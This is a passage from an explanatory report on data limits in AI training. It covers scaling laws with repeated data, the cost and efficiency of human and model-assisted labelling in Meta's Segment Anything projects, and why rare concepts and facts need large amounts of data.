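The first part is the English text, which never repeats and so keeps its full value. The second is the German text, which has the same kind of diminishing return that Muennighoff and colleagues used. The constant K sets how quickly repeats lose value, and t is the value of a German token relative to an English one. The predicted loss on German is E + A/D_eff^a + g × s, where the last term is a small penalty for giving German a larger share. A developer can try different values of s and pick the one with the lowest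 predicted loss.

With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the training mixture ranged from 9.5% for the smallest model to 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters. Mixtures chosen with the formula wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best possible choice, while those chosen with a formula that ignored repetition wasted 88%. The predictions were less reliable for a model larger than any used to fit the formula, explaining 65% of the variation in German loss rather than 95%.

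Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating the best text with accepting slightly worse text. They ranked web pages by quality and selected the top 1%, about 26 million tokens. After training on 30 billion tokens, loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with this selection and 2.33 with a broader selection extending to the top 10%. A strict quality filter can therefore create a shortage that a looser one would avoid.

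### Buying data or buying computing

If a developer can pay for either more data or more computing, the best split depends on their prices. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law for this purpose. In the notation used above, it is:

L = E + (L0 − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = p/N^a + q/D^b + c × N^g/U^d

L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three terms of h are the errors from too small a model, too little training and overfitting. Repeated tokens reduce the second term but only unique ones reduce the third, so buying a token and reusing one have different benefits. Bryant and Liu then find the model size, dataset and training length that give the lowest loss for a fixed budget. Their example covers four price levels, with the price of a token expressed as the number of arithmetic operations the same money would buy:

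| Type of data | Price of a token | Unique tokens bought | Epochs | Share of budget spent on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 320 billion | 1 | 0% |
| Web text | 10 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% |
| Licensed collections | 1 trillion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% |
| Expert or simulated data | 10 trillion | 0.86 billion | 1,250 | 86% |

The loss rises from 2.14 to 2.66 as the data gets more expensive. An increase makes sense, but the numbers should not guide a real purchase, because Bryant and Liu picked the overfitting constants for illustration. The 1,250 epochs also result partly from how they define loss. They use the lowest value at any point in a run, assuming the developer keeps the best version, so extra epochs can waste computing but never raise the loss. No other study here found a use for anywhere near that many epochs.

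### What unlimited parameters would save

Larger models learn more from each token, so a developer could in principle use a larger model in place of more data. The scaling law limits how far this can go. The argument for that limit starts from a compute-optimal model, one whose size and dataset give the lowest loss for its computing budget.

Computing is proportional to N × D, so making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less data. At the best balance, a small shift either way changes nothing, which requires:

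a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The error from limited size is therefore b/a times the error from limited data, and the two together are (a + b)/a times the error from limited data. Now let the model grow without limit. Its size error disappears, so the data error can rise by a factor of (a + b)/a before the loss is back where it started. Because the data error is proportional to 1/D^b, the developer can cut the data by a factor of:

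((a + b)/a)^(1/b)

With the published Chinchilla exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, 0.348 and 0.366, it is about 7.1. Chinchilla is very close to the best balance under the re-estimated law, with a size error of about 0.081 and a data error of about 0.075. An infinitely large model would have no size error, so it could match Chinchilla with a data error of 0.156, which would take a little under 200 billion tokens.

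Current models are overtrained rather than compute-optimal, which changes how much data a larger model could save. Llama 3 70B has the same size error as Chinchilla, but its 15 trillion training tokens reduce its data error to about 0.032. The re-estimated law implies that an infinitely large model could match it with about 460 billion tokens, or about 33 times fewer. Much of an overtrained model's data makes up for its small size, so a larger model could do without it.

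The calculation assumes that the errors from model size and from limited data add together, which is doubtful when data is scarce. Xu and colleagues found that larger models gained more from extra data, whereas under this assumption the loss would fall by the same amount for every model. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raises the sum of the two errors to a fitted power, which reduces prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The formula for the saving stays the same because the extra power cancels out, but the exponents have to be fitted again. A figure of seven or eight is a rough guide to the saving.

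### Models and people compared

People learn language from far less text than models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which reflects the high end of that range. For Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the difference is about 180,000-fold.

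One objection is that models start from nothing while people start with the results of evolution. Patel replies that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold anything like the parameters of a leading model, which take up terabytes. At two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, the genome is only 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his case. Evolution may instead have found good settings and goals for learning that still happens within a lifetime. Patel adds that evolution can't explain why a pretrained model still needs so many examples of each new skill. But the genome's small size also supports the other side, because if a good learning method fits in less than a gigabyte, AI researchers might find one too.

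Another objection is that people also learn by seeing, hearing and touching. Patel accepts that counting sensory input would raise a childhood's data to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which shrinks the gap to around a thousandfold. But blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and a deaf person who relies on signing and reading takes in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole doesn't matter, since a blind person still hears, touches and moves around.

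A third objection is that brains are bigger than models, so models may only need to grow. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and leading models at about 5 trillion parameters. He answers with the unlimited-parameters calculation, whose result he rounds to a factor of ten. That is too low for an overtrained model, as the Llama 3 example shows, but even 460 billion tokens is about 2,300 times what a person hears. Dividing by the fivefold saving from regularisation and ensembles still leaves a gap of more than 400-fold, even though this probably counts the benefit of larger models twice. So Patel is probably right that scaling up current methods would not make models learn as efficiently as people.

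The comparison exaggerates the gap in one respect. After 200 million words, a person speaks one or a few languages and knows a few subjects well, while a leading model can answer questions about law, chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages. The model needs some of its extra data for that breadth, and nobody knows how many tokens it would need to learn only what one adult knows.

Patel also doubts that low sample efficiency matters for every purpose. A person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training. A model can read them once, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions. This works for common tasks, for which developers can collect or create plenty of examples, but less well for jobs that keep producing problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel counts software engineering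 among these jobs, and he expects demand for human software engineers to be higher in 2028 than when he wrote the essay.

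## Which data need human labels, and what labels cost

Better training methods can extract more from a dataset, but they cannot recover information the dataset lacks. The argument's third premise is that data for images, video and skills lack so much information that people have to supply it with labels. This is true of only some kinds of training, depending on what the model has to learn.

### Training without labels

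Self-supervised learning trains a model on tasks built from the data itself, such as predicting the next token in text. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model with 7 billion parameters that Meta trained this way. The model learns to give similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph and to predict the features of patches that have been hidden.

Siméoni and colleagues then froze the model, meaning they stopped changing its parameters, and used its outputs for other tasks. The frozen model beat specialised systems at finding objects in photographs and sorting every pixel of a scene by category. Compared with models trained on pictures with text, it was about as good at recognising what a picture shows and much better at tasks that need detail about each part, such as outlining objects.

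*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to more than a million hours of internet video. The model predicts a numerical summary of the hidden parts of a clip rather than the pixels, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. With its weights frozen and a small classifier added, the model correctly named 77.3% of the actions in Something-Something v2, a test of fine movements. On a test of kitchen videos, it predicted what the person would do next 44% better than the previous best model.

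These results still required human labels, because the small component for each task learns from labelled examples. But the labels are used only at the end, to teach that task. DINOv3's outputs clearly separate roads, houses and greenery in an aerial photograph, but self-supervised learning doesn't attach a word to any of them.

### Text that comes with the picture

The web supplies many of the missing names for free, because people post pictures next to text. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that encodes pictures and another that encodes text. Training pulls the two networks' outputs together when a picture and a text appeared together, and pushes them apart when they did not. A user can then type "a photo of a kettle" and find the pictures whose outputs are closest to that text's output, even though nobody labelled kettles for the purpose. Siméoni and colleagues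 note that recent successors to CLIP trained on more than 40 billion pairs of pictures and text.

This link between words and pictures can reduce the need for labels in other tasks. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) introduced SAM, a Meta model that outlines objects, in *Segment Anything*. They had millions of outlines but no names for them. They trained a version of SAM to find an object from CLIP's encoding of its picture, then gave it CLIP's encoding of a phrase instead. The model could then outline an object from a phrase such as "a wheel", though it often needed an extra click to find the right one.

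Text found on the web rarely describes where an object ends or what happens in each second of a video. Developers can pay people to write or speak captions with these details, which give a model words for actions and for how things relate. A model may not need many of these captions. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model only after training it on video without text, and the combined model had the best results for its size on several video question-answering tests, although many researchers had expected that a video model would need text from the start.

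### Outlines and specialist judgement

Outlining objects in photographs takes a great deal of human labour. For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) collected 328,000 everyday photographs and had online workers outline 2.5 million objects. Eight workers per picture marked which of 91 kinds of object it contained, which took about 20,000 hours in total. Eight more per picture marked the position of every object, which took about 10,000 hours. A single worker then drew each outline, at 22 hours per thousand, or 55,000 hours in all. These three steps took 85,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work, not including the time three to five other people spent checking each outline.

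*Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) uses these figures to estimate that labeling an object takes about 122 seconds, with 79 seconds spent drawing the outline and the rest spent finding and naming the object. Drawing a box instead of an outline reduces the total to about 50 seconds.

Labelling every pixel of a street scene takes far longer. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), 5,000 images took more than 90 minutes each to label carefully, and another 20,000 took less than 7 minutes each to label roughly. The rough version gave 97% of the pixels it labelled the same category as the careful version. The extra time therefore went mostly on exact boundaries and on pixels the rough version left blank. For difficult driving scenes, *MUSES* (2024) reports labelling times of between 3 hours and 8 hours 40 minutes per image, and 11,827 hours for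 the whole dataset. Between 44% and 50% of that time went on a second person looking for the first one's mistakes.

Other labels, such as a radiologist's note of a fracture, depend on specialist judgement rather than patience, and drawing tools don't speed up that judgement.

The best evidence on how much outlines improve performance comes from *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025). The SAM 3 model takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object. It is scored out of 100 by multiplying a measure of whether it recognises that the object is present by a measure of how well the outlines fit. A reduced version trained only on existing public datasets scored 23.7, and adding the team's new high-quality labels raised this to 45.5. The first 1% of the new labels, about 1.5 million image-phrase pairs, produced almost half of the improvement.

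### Disagreement between annotators

Annotators given the same task produce different labels. The usual measure of agreement between two outlines is overlap, the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. Mintun and colleagues cite earlier estimates that two people outlining the same object reach an overlap of 85% to 91%.

People agree much less when they also have to decide what counts. Carion and colleagues had three annotators independently outline everything that matched a phrase. When they scored one randomly chosen annotator against another, the result was 55.5 out of 100. When they chose the closest pair for each phrase, it was 76.2. Much of the difference comes from phrases with more than one valid reading, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame. (SAM 3's published score of 54.1 looks almost equal to the 55.5, but it counts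 the best match among three annotators. The fair comparison is with a human score of 72.8.)

Disagreement limits what a test can show, because even a perfect model can't match all the annotators when they contradict each other. In training, random mistakes tend to cancel out, so a model can become slightly more reliable than the people who labeled its data. Carion and colleagues trained a model to judge the quality of outlines, and it agreed with the majority of annotators 77.7% of the time, compared with 75% for an individual person. But differences of interpretation don't cancel out, so if half the annotators include the mirror's frame and half leave it out, the model learns to produce both outlines with 50% confidence in each.

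Models also learn annotators' habits. Mintun and colleagues compared SAM with a model trained on LVIS, a dataset with about 1,200 kinds of object. The LVIS-trained model scored higher on the LVIS test, 46.6 against 44.7, but people who looked at the outlines preferred SAM's. That model probably scored higher because it had learned quirks of the dataset, whose outlines are simple polygons without holes.

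Hospitals and researchers can reduce random error by asking several specialists to read each scan. If each radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896), at three times the cost. The real gain would be smaller, because a fracture that one radiologist misses is usually hard for the others to see too.

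### What an hour of video would cost

The cost of labelling video depends mostly on how much detail the developer wants. Suppose annotators cost $10 an hour, five objects are always in view, and nobody checks the work. Suppose also that captioning a 15-second clip takes a minute, including watching it. *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) uses 7 seconds for drawing a box and 1 second for a tag, so a named box takes 8 seconds. An outline takes 79.2 seconds, as it did for COCO.

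| Level of detail | Amount of labelling | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 240 clips | 4 | $40 |
| Named boxes, one frame a second | 18,000 boxes | 40 | $400 |
| Outlines, six frames a second | 108,000 outlines | 2,376 | $23,760 |

Outlines take longer than boxes partly because the frame rate is higher. At one frame a second, outlines would take 396 hours, still ten times as long as boxes. Checking the labels as extensively as *MUSES* reports would nearly double every figure.

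Captioning a million hours of video, roughly the amount Assran and colleagues used, would cost $40 million. Drawing boxes would cost $400 million, and drawing outlines almost $24 billion. The third premise, that nobody could outline the world's video by hand, is therefore correct. But a developer who trains on unlabelled video first needs labels for only a small part of it, and people no longer have to label that part by hand.

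### Labelling with a model in the loop

Developers can reduce labeling costs by having the model they are training propose labels for people to correct. Retraining the model on the corrections improves its next proposals. Eventually people only need to check the proposals, and for some data another model can do the checking. Meta recorded how much human time this saved in its three Segment Anything projects. The units in the table differ, so the times are comparable only within each project.

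| Project | What people did | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | Outlined objects with an early version's help | 34 seconds per outline |
| SAM | The same, with a retrained version | 14 seconds per outline |
| SAM | Outlined harder objects that the model had missed | 34 seconds per outline |
| SAM 2 | Outlined an object in every frame, using SAM | 37.8 seconds per frame |
| SAM 2 | Corrected an early video model | 7.4 seconds per frame |
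| SAM 2 | Corrected the full SAM 2 | 4.5 seconds per frame |
| SAM 3 | Started from a phrase and an image | 90 seconds per pair |
| SAM 3 | Checked and corrected proposals | 50 seconds per pair |
| SAM 3 | Only corrected, while models did the checking | 23 seconds per pair |

For SAM, annotators clicked on an object, the model drew an outline, and the annotators corrected it. Mintun and colleagues retrained the model six times during this stage. In the next stage, the model filled in the objects it detected with high confidence and annotators added the rest, and the time per outline rose back to its starting level. At these speeds, the two stages took between 72,000 and 96,000 hours for 10.2 million outlines. COCO took about as much labour for 2.5 million, although its objects are also named.

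Mintun and colleagues then had SAM outline objects without human help. They gave it a grid of 1,024 points on each of 11 million photographs and kept the 1.1 billion outlines to which the model assigned high confidence. When professionals corrected a sample of about 50,000, 94% of the outlines overlapped the corrected version by more than 90%. That is higher than the usual agreement between two people, but the test was easier because the professionals started from SAM's outline rather than an unmarked image.

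*SAM 2* (2024) extended the method to video. Annotators outlined an object once, the model tracked it through the clip, and the annotators clicked to correct the outline where it drifted. In the end they had to edit only 19% of frames. At 4.5 seconds per frame, the outlines in the example above would take 135 hours instead of 2,376, and the cost would drop from $23,760 to $1,350.

SAM 3 added object names to the task, which raised the question of whether a named object is present at all. For each phrase, SAM 3 proposes outlines. One checker accepts or rejects them, another checks whether any matching object still lacks an outline, and a person corrects whatever fails. People did both checks at first. Carion and colleagues then trained versions of Llama 3.2, a Meta language model that accepts images, to imitate the human verdicts and take over.

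They timed the arrangement on unusual foods and drinks that neither SAM 3 nor the checkers had trained on. Simply showing the annotators SAM 3's proposals saved only 4 of the 90 seconds. Most of the saving came from dividing the work into separate checks and having models do them.

About six-sevenths of the time saved came from confirming that objects were absent. In 88.5% of the pairs, the phrase names something that is not in the picture, and the time for each of these fell from 71 seconds to 6. When the object was there, outlining it still took 152 seconds, down from 236.

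### How much the machine's share is worth

Machines produced most of the labels in all three projects. They made 99.1% of the labels for SAM and 70% of the tracks for SAM 2, each of which follows one object through a video clip. Carion and colleagues made 1.4 billion outlines with no human involvement, compared with 52 million in the dataset that people helped to check and correct.

These shares exaggerate what the machine labels contributed. *SAM 2* reports that 451,700 automatic tracks raised accuracy on its own test videos by 0.7 points, while the 197,000 tracks from the last stage with people had raised it by 3.7. In the SAM 3 experiments, roughly 600 million machine-only outlines improved the score from 23.7 to 32.8. The 52 million better ones improved it to 45.5 by themselves, and both together reached 47.4. (The better labels had an advantage, because they resembled the test data more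 closely.)

Machine labels did better when Carion and colleagues used them to teach SAM 3 a new subject. They left food and drink out of its training, then added it back with machine labels that were unchecked, checked by models, or checked and corrected by people. The unchecked labels helped a little. The model-checked labels eventually helped about as much as the human-checked ones, with no human work on the new subject. However, this worked only when half the training data consisted of high-quality labels on other subjects, which a developer would still have to pay for.

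Automatic labeling also takes computing power. SAM 3 needs two high-end Nvidia H200 chips to follow ten objects at normal video speed, and eight to follow 64. Meta's later update, SAM 3.1, processes all the objects together and removes much of the repeated work.

### Captions written by models

Models can also write captions, and SAM 3 got many of its phrases this way. One model described a picture, and another broke the description into phrases such as "striped cat". Some phrases, such as "it" and "middle", were useless, so Carion and colleagues trained another model to remove them.

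The main weakness of machine-written captions is their limited coverage. On ordinary web pictures, a model trained with machine-only labels scored 34.5, compared with 40.3 for one trained with the better labels. The gap was wider on food and drink, where the test includes names like kefir and pastille: 30.1 compared with 53.3. Carion and colleagues attribute this wider gap to the limited range of pictures and phrases in the machine-made set. Increasing the machine-labelled data 45-fold improved the food and drink score by only four points.

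To cover less common things, they took a list of 22.4 million concepts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For concepts they wanted to add, they collected reference pictures and searched the web images for similar ones.

### Choosing what to label

Active learning means choosing the examples that the current model would learn most from, usually those it gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. Data pruning means dropping examples that would add little. Carion and colleagues did both, removing phrases that already had enough labels or that SAM 3 handled well and looking for phrases that led it to make mistakes.

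For a picture of a grey Siamese cat, the system might suggest "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua". If SAM 3 outlined the cat as a Chihuahua, that phrase became a training example. Adding up to 30 of these misleading phrases per image raised the score from 28.3 to 43.0. Nearly all of the improvement was in recognising whether an object was present, and the measure of how well outlines fit hardly changed.

For video, they began with a pool on the order of a million hours and kept 52,500 short clips. Filters removed still scenes and clips with only a few objects, so annotators spent their time on crowded scenes where the model was likely to lose track of objects.

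Selection helps with unlabelled data too. Assran and colleagues filtered a large set of YouTube clips to resemble several smaller, carefully collected video datasets. A model trained on the filtered set scored 1.4 points higher, on average, than one trained on the unfiltered set. Expanding their original dataset from 2 million to 22 million videos had raised the score by only 1.0 point. This is another way that training without labels depends on human effort, because people built the datasets that guided the filtering.

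### Where model-assisted labelling breaks down

When a model helps with labelling, its mistakes can pass into the labels and from there into the next model. Annotators notice large errors more easily than small ones, so in *SAM 2*, outlines drawn with the model's help always closely matched the hand-made versions for large objects, but only 73% did for small objects. The SAM 2 team labelled its test videos with the slow frame-by-frame method, without SAM 2, to keep such errors out of the tests.

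Proposals can also waste time. When Carion and colleagues gave annotators machine-made tracks for difficult videos, the work took 40% longer than starting from nothing. The annotators found 9% more objects, but each object still took over a quarter longer because they had to inspect and repair every track. Starting from nothing took about 15 minutes per object. If the clips were as long as the average in SAM 3's training videos, that is roughly 11 seconds per object per frame, so $1,350 for an hour of outlines is probably too low for crowded scenes.

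The model also saves less time on images unlike those it was trained on. In *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024), SAM cut the time to outline chest X-rays by only a third, because it works best on objects with sharp edges and high contrast. Adapting the model to a subject can help. *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026) adapted SAM to find avalanches in satellite radar images, and an expert who tested it on 25 images worked about 60% faster.

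Rare things are harder because the model may have nothing to propose. SAM 3 does poorly on aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images it hasn't been trained on. Carion and colleagues partly got around this by asking the model for a broader category and attaching the specific name afterwards. In their example, the broader category for *Zanclus cornutus* is "frog", but it is a reef fish. A checker without specialist knowledge could easily miss that mistake. Even for food, annotators had to look up unfamiliar names before they could say whether the item was in the picture.

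But a model that fails on a new category may need very few labels to improve. Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on 100 specialised image collections. It scored 15.2 with no extra training and 36.5 after training on ten examples of each category. The second score is still low, but the developer paid for ten labels per category rather than thousands.

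## Why rare cases need so much data

Labelling ten pictures of a rare reef fish costs little, but someone has to find the pictures first. The argument's fourth premise depends on how much searching that takes, which a simple formula describes.

### The arithmetic of the long tail

In many collections of words, objects or events, an item's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common item turns up about half as often as the most common one, and the 100th turns up about 1% as often. Statisticians call this pattern a Zipf distribution, after the linguist George Zipf.

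Suppose a developer wants a model to recognise 100,000 concepts whose frequencies follow this pattern exactly, and needs 1,000 examples of each. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100,000 is about 12.09, so the concept at rank k makes up 1/(12.09 × k) of all samples. The 10th concept accounts for about one sample in 121, so collecting 1,000 examples of it takes about 121,000 random samples. The 10,000th accounts for about one in 121,000, so collecting 1,000 examples takes about 121 million samples. Those samples also include about 10 million examples of the most common concept, when the developer needs only 1,000.

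| Random samples | Rarest concept with 1,000 examples | Share of encounters covered |
|---|---|---|
| 121,000 | 10th | 24% |
| 1.2 million | 100th | 43% |
| 12 million | 1,000th | 62% |
| 121 million | 10,000th | 81% |
| 1.2 billion | 100,000th | 100% |

The last column assumes that each concept comes up in use as often as it appears in the data. Each tenfold increase in data then adds about 19 percentage points to the score. A model that has learned the 10,000 most common concepts scores 81%, even though it fails on 90% of the concepts on the list. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) raises this problem for language models, whose standard tests tend to hide failures on rare knowledge.

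### How a long tail produces a power law

Frequencies can also fall faster than 1/rank. Suppose they are proportional to k^-(1+s), where k is the rank and s is a positive number, and that a model learns a concept once it has seen T examples. The error left after D random samples follows in three steps (leaving out constants):

1. The concept at rank k appears about D × k^-(1+s) times. The rarest concept the model has learned is therefore at the rank n where D × n^-(1+s) = T, which gives n = (D/T)^(1/(1+s)).
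2. The model still fails on everything rarer than that. Adding up the frequencies of all concepts beyond rank n gives a total proportional to n^-s.
3. Putting the first result into the second gives an error proportional to (D/T)^(-s/(1+s)), which falls as D^(-s/(1+s)).

With s = 0.4, the exponent is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. Halving the error then takes about 11 times as much data, close to the 12 times implied by the published Chinchilla exponent.

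*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this law for a simple learner that memorises the correct label of every item it meets and fails on all others. Here T is 1, and the error is the probability that the next item is new. Most of the error comes from items with a frequency of about one in D, which a sample of D items may or may not contain. The result depends on the shape of the tail. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, much faster than researchers usually observe.

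In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to neural networks and added the threshold T. They assumed that a network's abilities come in discrete units, such as a single fact or a method for adding numbers, that the network learns the most useful units first, and that the units' frequencies of use follow a power law. To test the mechanism, they trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks with s = 0.4. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, once they had enough data for it, but the average error fell smoothly, roughly as the law predicts.

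Real language models fit the theory less neatly. When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across models of increasing size, the error on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that predicting a token usually takes several skills. Their theory also links the two exponents of the scaling law, with b = a/(1 + a). For the published Chinchilla value of a, 0.34, this predicts a b of 0.25, not far from the published 0.28. But when Besiroglu and colleagues refit the law, they got 0.35 for a, which predicts a b of 0.26, and 0.37 for b. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory predicts the size exponent well but usually underestimates how fast error falls with training time.

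Both theories assume that each item needs its own examples and that examples of one item do not help with another. The fourth premise depends on the same assumption, so it is weaker wherever models can transfer knowledge from common cases to rare ones.

### Concept frequency in image models

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that rare cases need so much data. In a zero-shot test, a model has to recognise categories without any extra training on them. Many researchers had taken success on these tests as a sign that models could handle unfamiliar concepts. Udandarao and colleagues asked whether the concepts were already common in the training data.

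The study covered 10 versions of CLIP and 24 models that generate pictures from text. The training data came from five public datasets, each with 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. The 4,029 concepts came from 27 tests and included objects, scenes and activities such as brushing teeth. To count a concept, the researchers searched the captions for its words, ran an image-tagging model over the pictures, and counted only the pairs in which both matched. Checking both mattered because the caption and the picture had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset.

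Each tenfold increase in a concept's examples went with roughly the same gain in performance, so steady improvement required exponentially more data. This trend appeared in all 16 main comparisons, across different datasets, model designs and tasks. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset, so switching to another web collection would not fill many of the gaps.

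Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contains pictures very similar to those in the tests. They removed the 50 million most similar pictures from a dataset of 200 million. CLIP's accuracy dropped substantially but was still higher for common concepts. The same trend appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures with a different mix of concepts.

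A test called Let It Wag! covers 290 of the least frequent concepts, including the wormsnake, the tropical kingbird and eggnog, using 130,000 pictures with hand-checked labels. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, by up to 20 percentage points. Among the stronger models, however, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

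These results show a strong correlation, but frequency may not be the only cause. Some rare concepts are also inherently harder to recognize. For example, people also have difficulty telling a wormsnake from other small brown snakes.

### Rare facts in language models

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in text and tested its cause more directly. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Human annotators given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not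 simply harder.

To test whether relevant documents in the training data caused higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had had few, which the first model could rarely answer either.

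They also estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare facts, although their introduction gives 10^15. The larger figure comes from extending a trend, measured over a 300-fold range of model sizes, by a further factor of more than five million. The estimate is better evidence that increasing model size alone is an inefficient solution than that models cannot learn rare facts.

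### Rare facts and concepts in newer models

Larger models still know more obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on seven tiers of questions, from well-known facts to the research field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Among the 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. At a given size, models from 2026 did no better than models from 2023. Small models have improved rapidly at reasoning, but a model has to store a fact such as the year a museum opened because it can't work it out as it would a sum.

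Even so, the best models now answer many obscure questions correctly. The sixth tier consists of questions that a trillion-parameter open model got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 67% of them correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-5. On the seventh and hardest tier, the leading models scored 22% to 28%, partly through lucky guesses.

Missing data does not explain every failure on a rare fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the fact and asking it to supply the rest. They then tested recall with ordinary questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately.

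Most of the difference between rare and popular facts came from recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering raised those figures by 11 and 20 points, with no new training data. This is consistent with Li's results, because the subjects of even Wikipedia's least-read pages are better documented than a researcher with a few dozen citations.

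Image models have made less consistent progress. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models that, like CLIP, match pictures with text, using pictures of 560 unusual concepts, such as fictional objects and familiar things from odd viewpoints. On a harder subset, average recognition rose from 23% for models from 2021 to 52% for models from 2025. However, the researchers chose that subset using an early CLIP model's scores, which made the oldest models look worse. On the full set, models from 2022 averaged 73.6% and models from 2025 averaged 72.5%. The concepts are unusual, but nobody counted how often they appear in the training data, so this is only indirect evidence about the frequency trend.

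More direct evidence suggests that the trend persists. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that models recognize an emotion more accurately when its name is more common in written text, in both English and Chinese.

Chat models that accept pictures often have the relevant knowledge but fail to connect it to the picture. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, with 9 to 30 billion parameters, on 1,257 questions about subjects that appeared only in a picture. On average, 76% of errors came from mistaking the subject for something else. The models answered 85% of those questions correctly when given the subject's name.

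### Alternatives to random sampling

The evidence shows that waiting for rare cases to turn up at random takes a very large amount of data. It does not show a hard limit, because developers can look for rare cases, supply information about them when the model needs it, or rely on what these cases have in common with ordinary ones.

The simplest alternative is targeted collection, which takes 1,000 pictures for the 10,000th concept instead of 121 million. It saves much less when it has to cover the whole list, because 1,000 examples of each of 100,000 concepts is 100 million pictures, one-twelfth of what random sampling would take. Targeting therefore helps most when the developer knows which rare cases matter.

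When frequencies fall faster than 1/rank, targeting also makes the error fall faster as data grows. If a developer starts with the most common concepts and collects only T examples of each, D samples cover D/T concepts, and the error falls as D^(-s) instead of D^(-s/(1+s)). For s = 0.4, halving the error takes less than six times the data instead of eleven times.

The trend that Udandarao and colleagues found also makes it look worthwhile to deliberately add pictures of rare things. If the trend holds for pictures added this way, going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of wormsnakes would improve accuracy on wormsnakes as much as going from 100,000 to 1 million pictures of dogs would improve accuracy on dogs, but would take only 900 new pictures instead of 900,000.

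Developers can also train more often on the rare examples they already have. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that groups similar training examples and samples more from the rare groups. The resulting model did better on rare concepts than one trained on twice as many samples, and almost as well on common ones. Commercial developers may still prefer a mix that favors common cases. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a dataset of named things in which famous ones appear more often, so that the model learns them well, and obscure ones appear in smaller proportions, to keep the coverage broad.

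Targeting requires some idea of what to look for. Lists such as the Wikidata concepts used for SAM 3 include only things that somebody has named. Active learning can find unnamed cases in a pool of recordings, but only if the pool contains them, which is a particular problem for rare events on roads.

For facts, a developer can use retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. One document can then be enough, whereas training would need thousands. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right paragraph, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. An ordinary search program did not always find the right paragraph, but it also helped most with rare facts.

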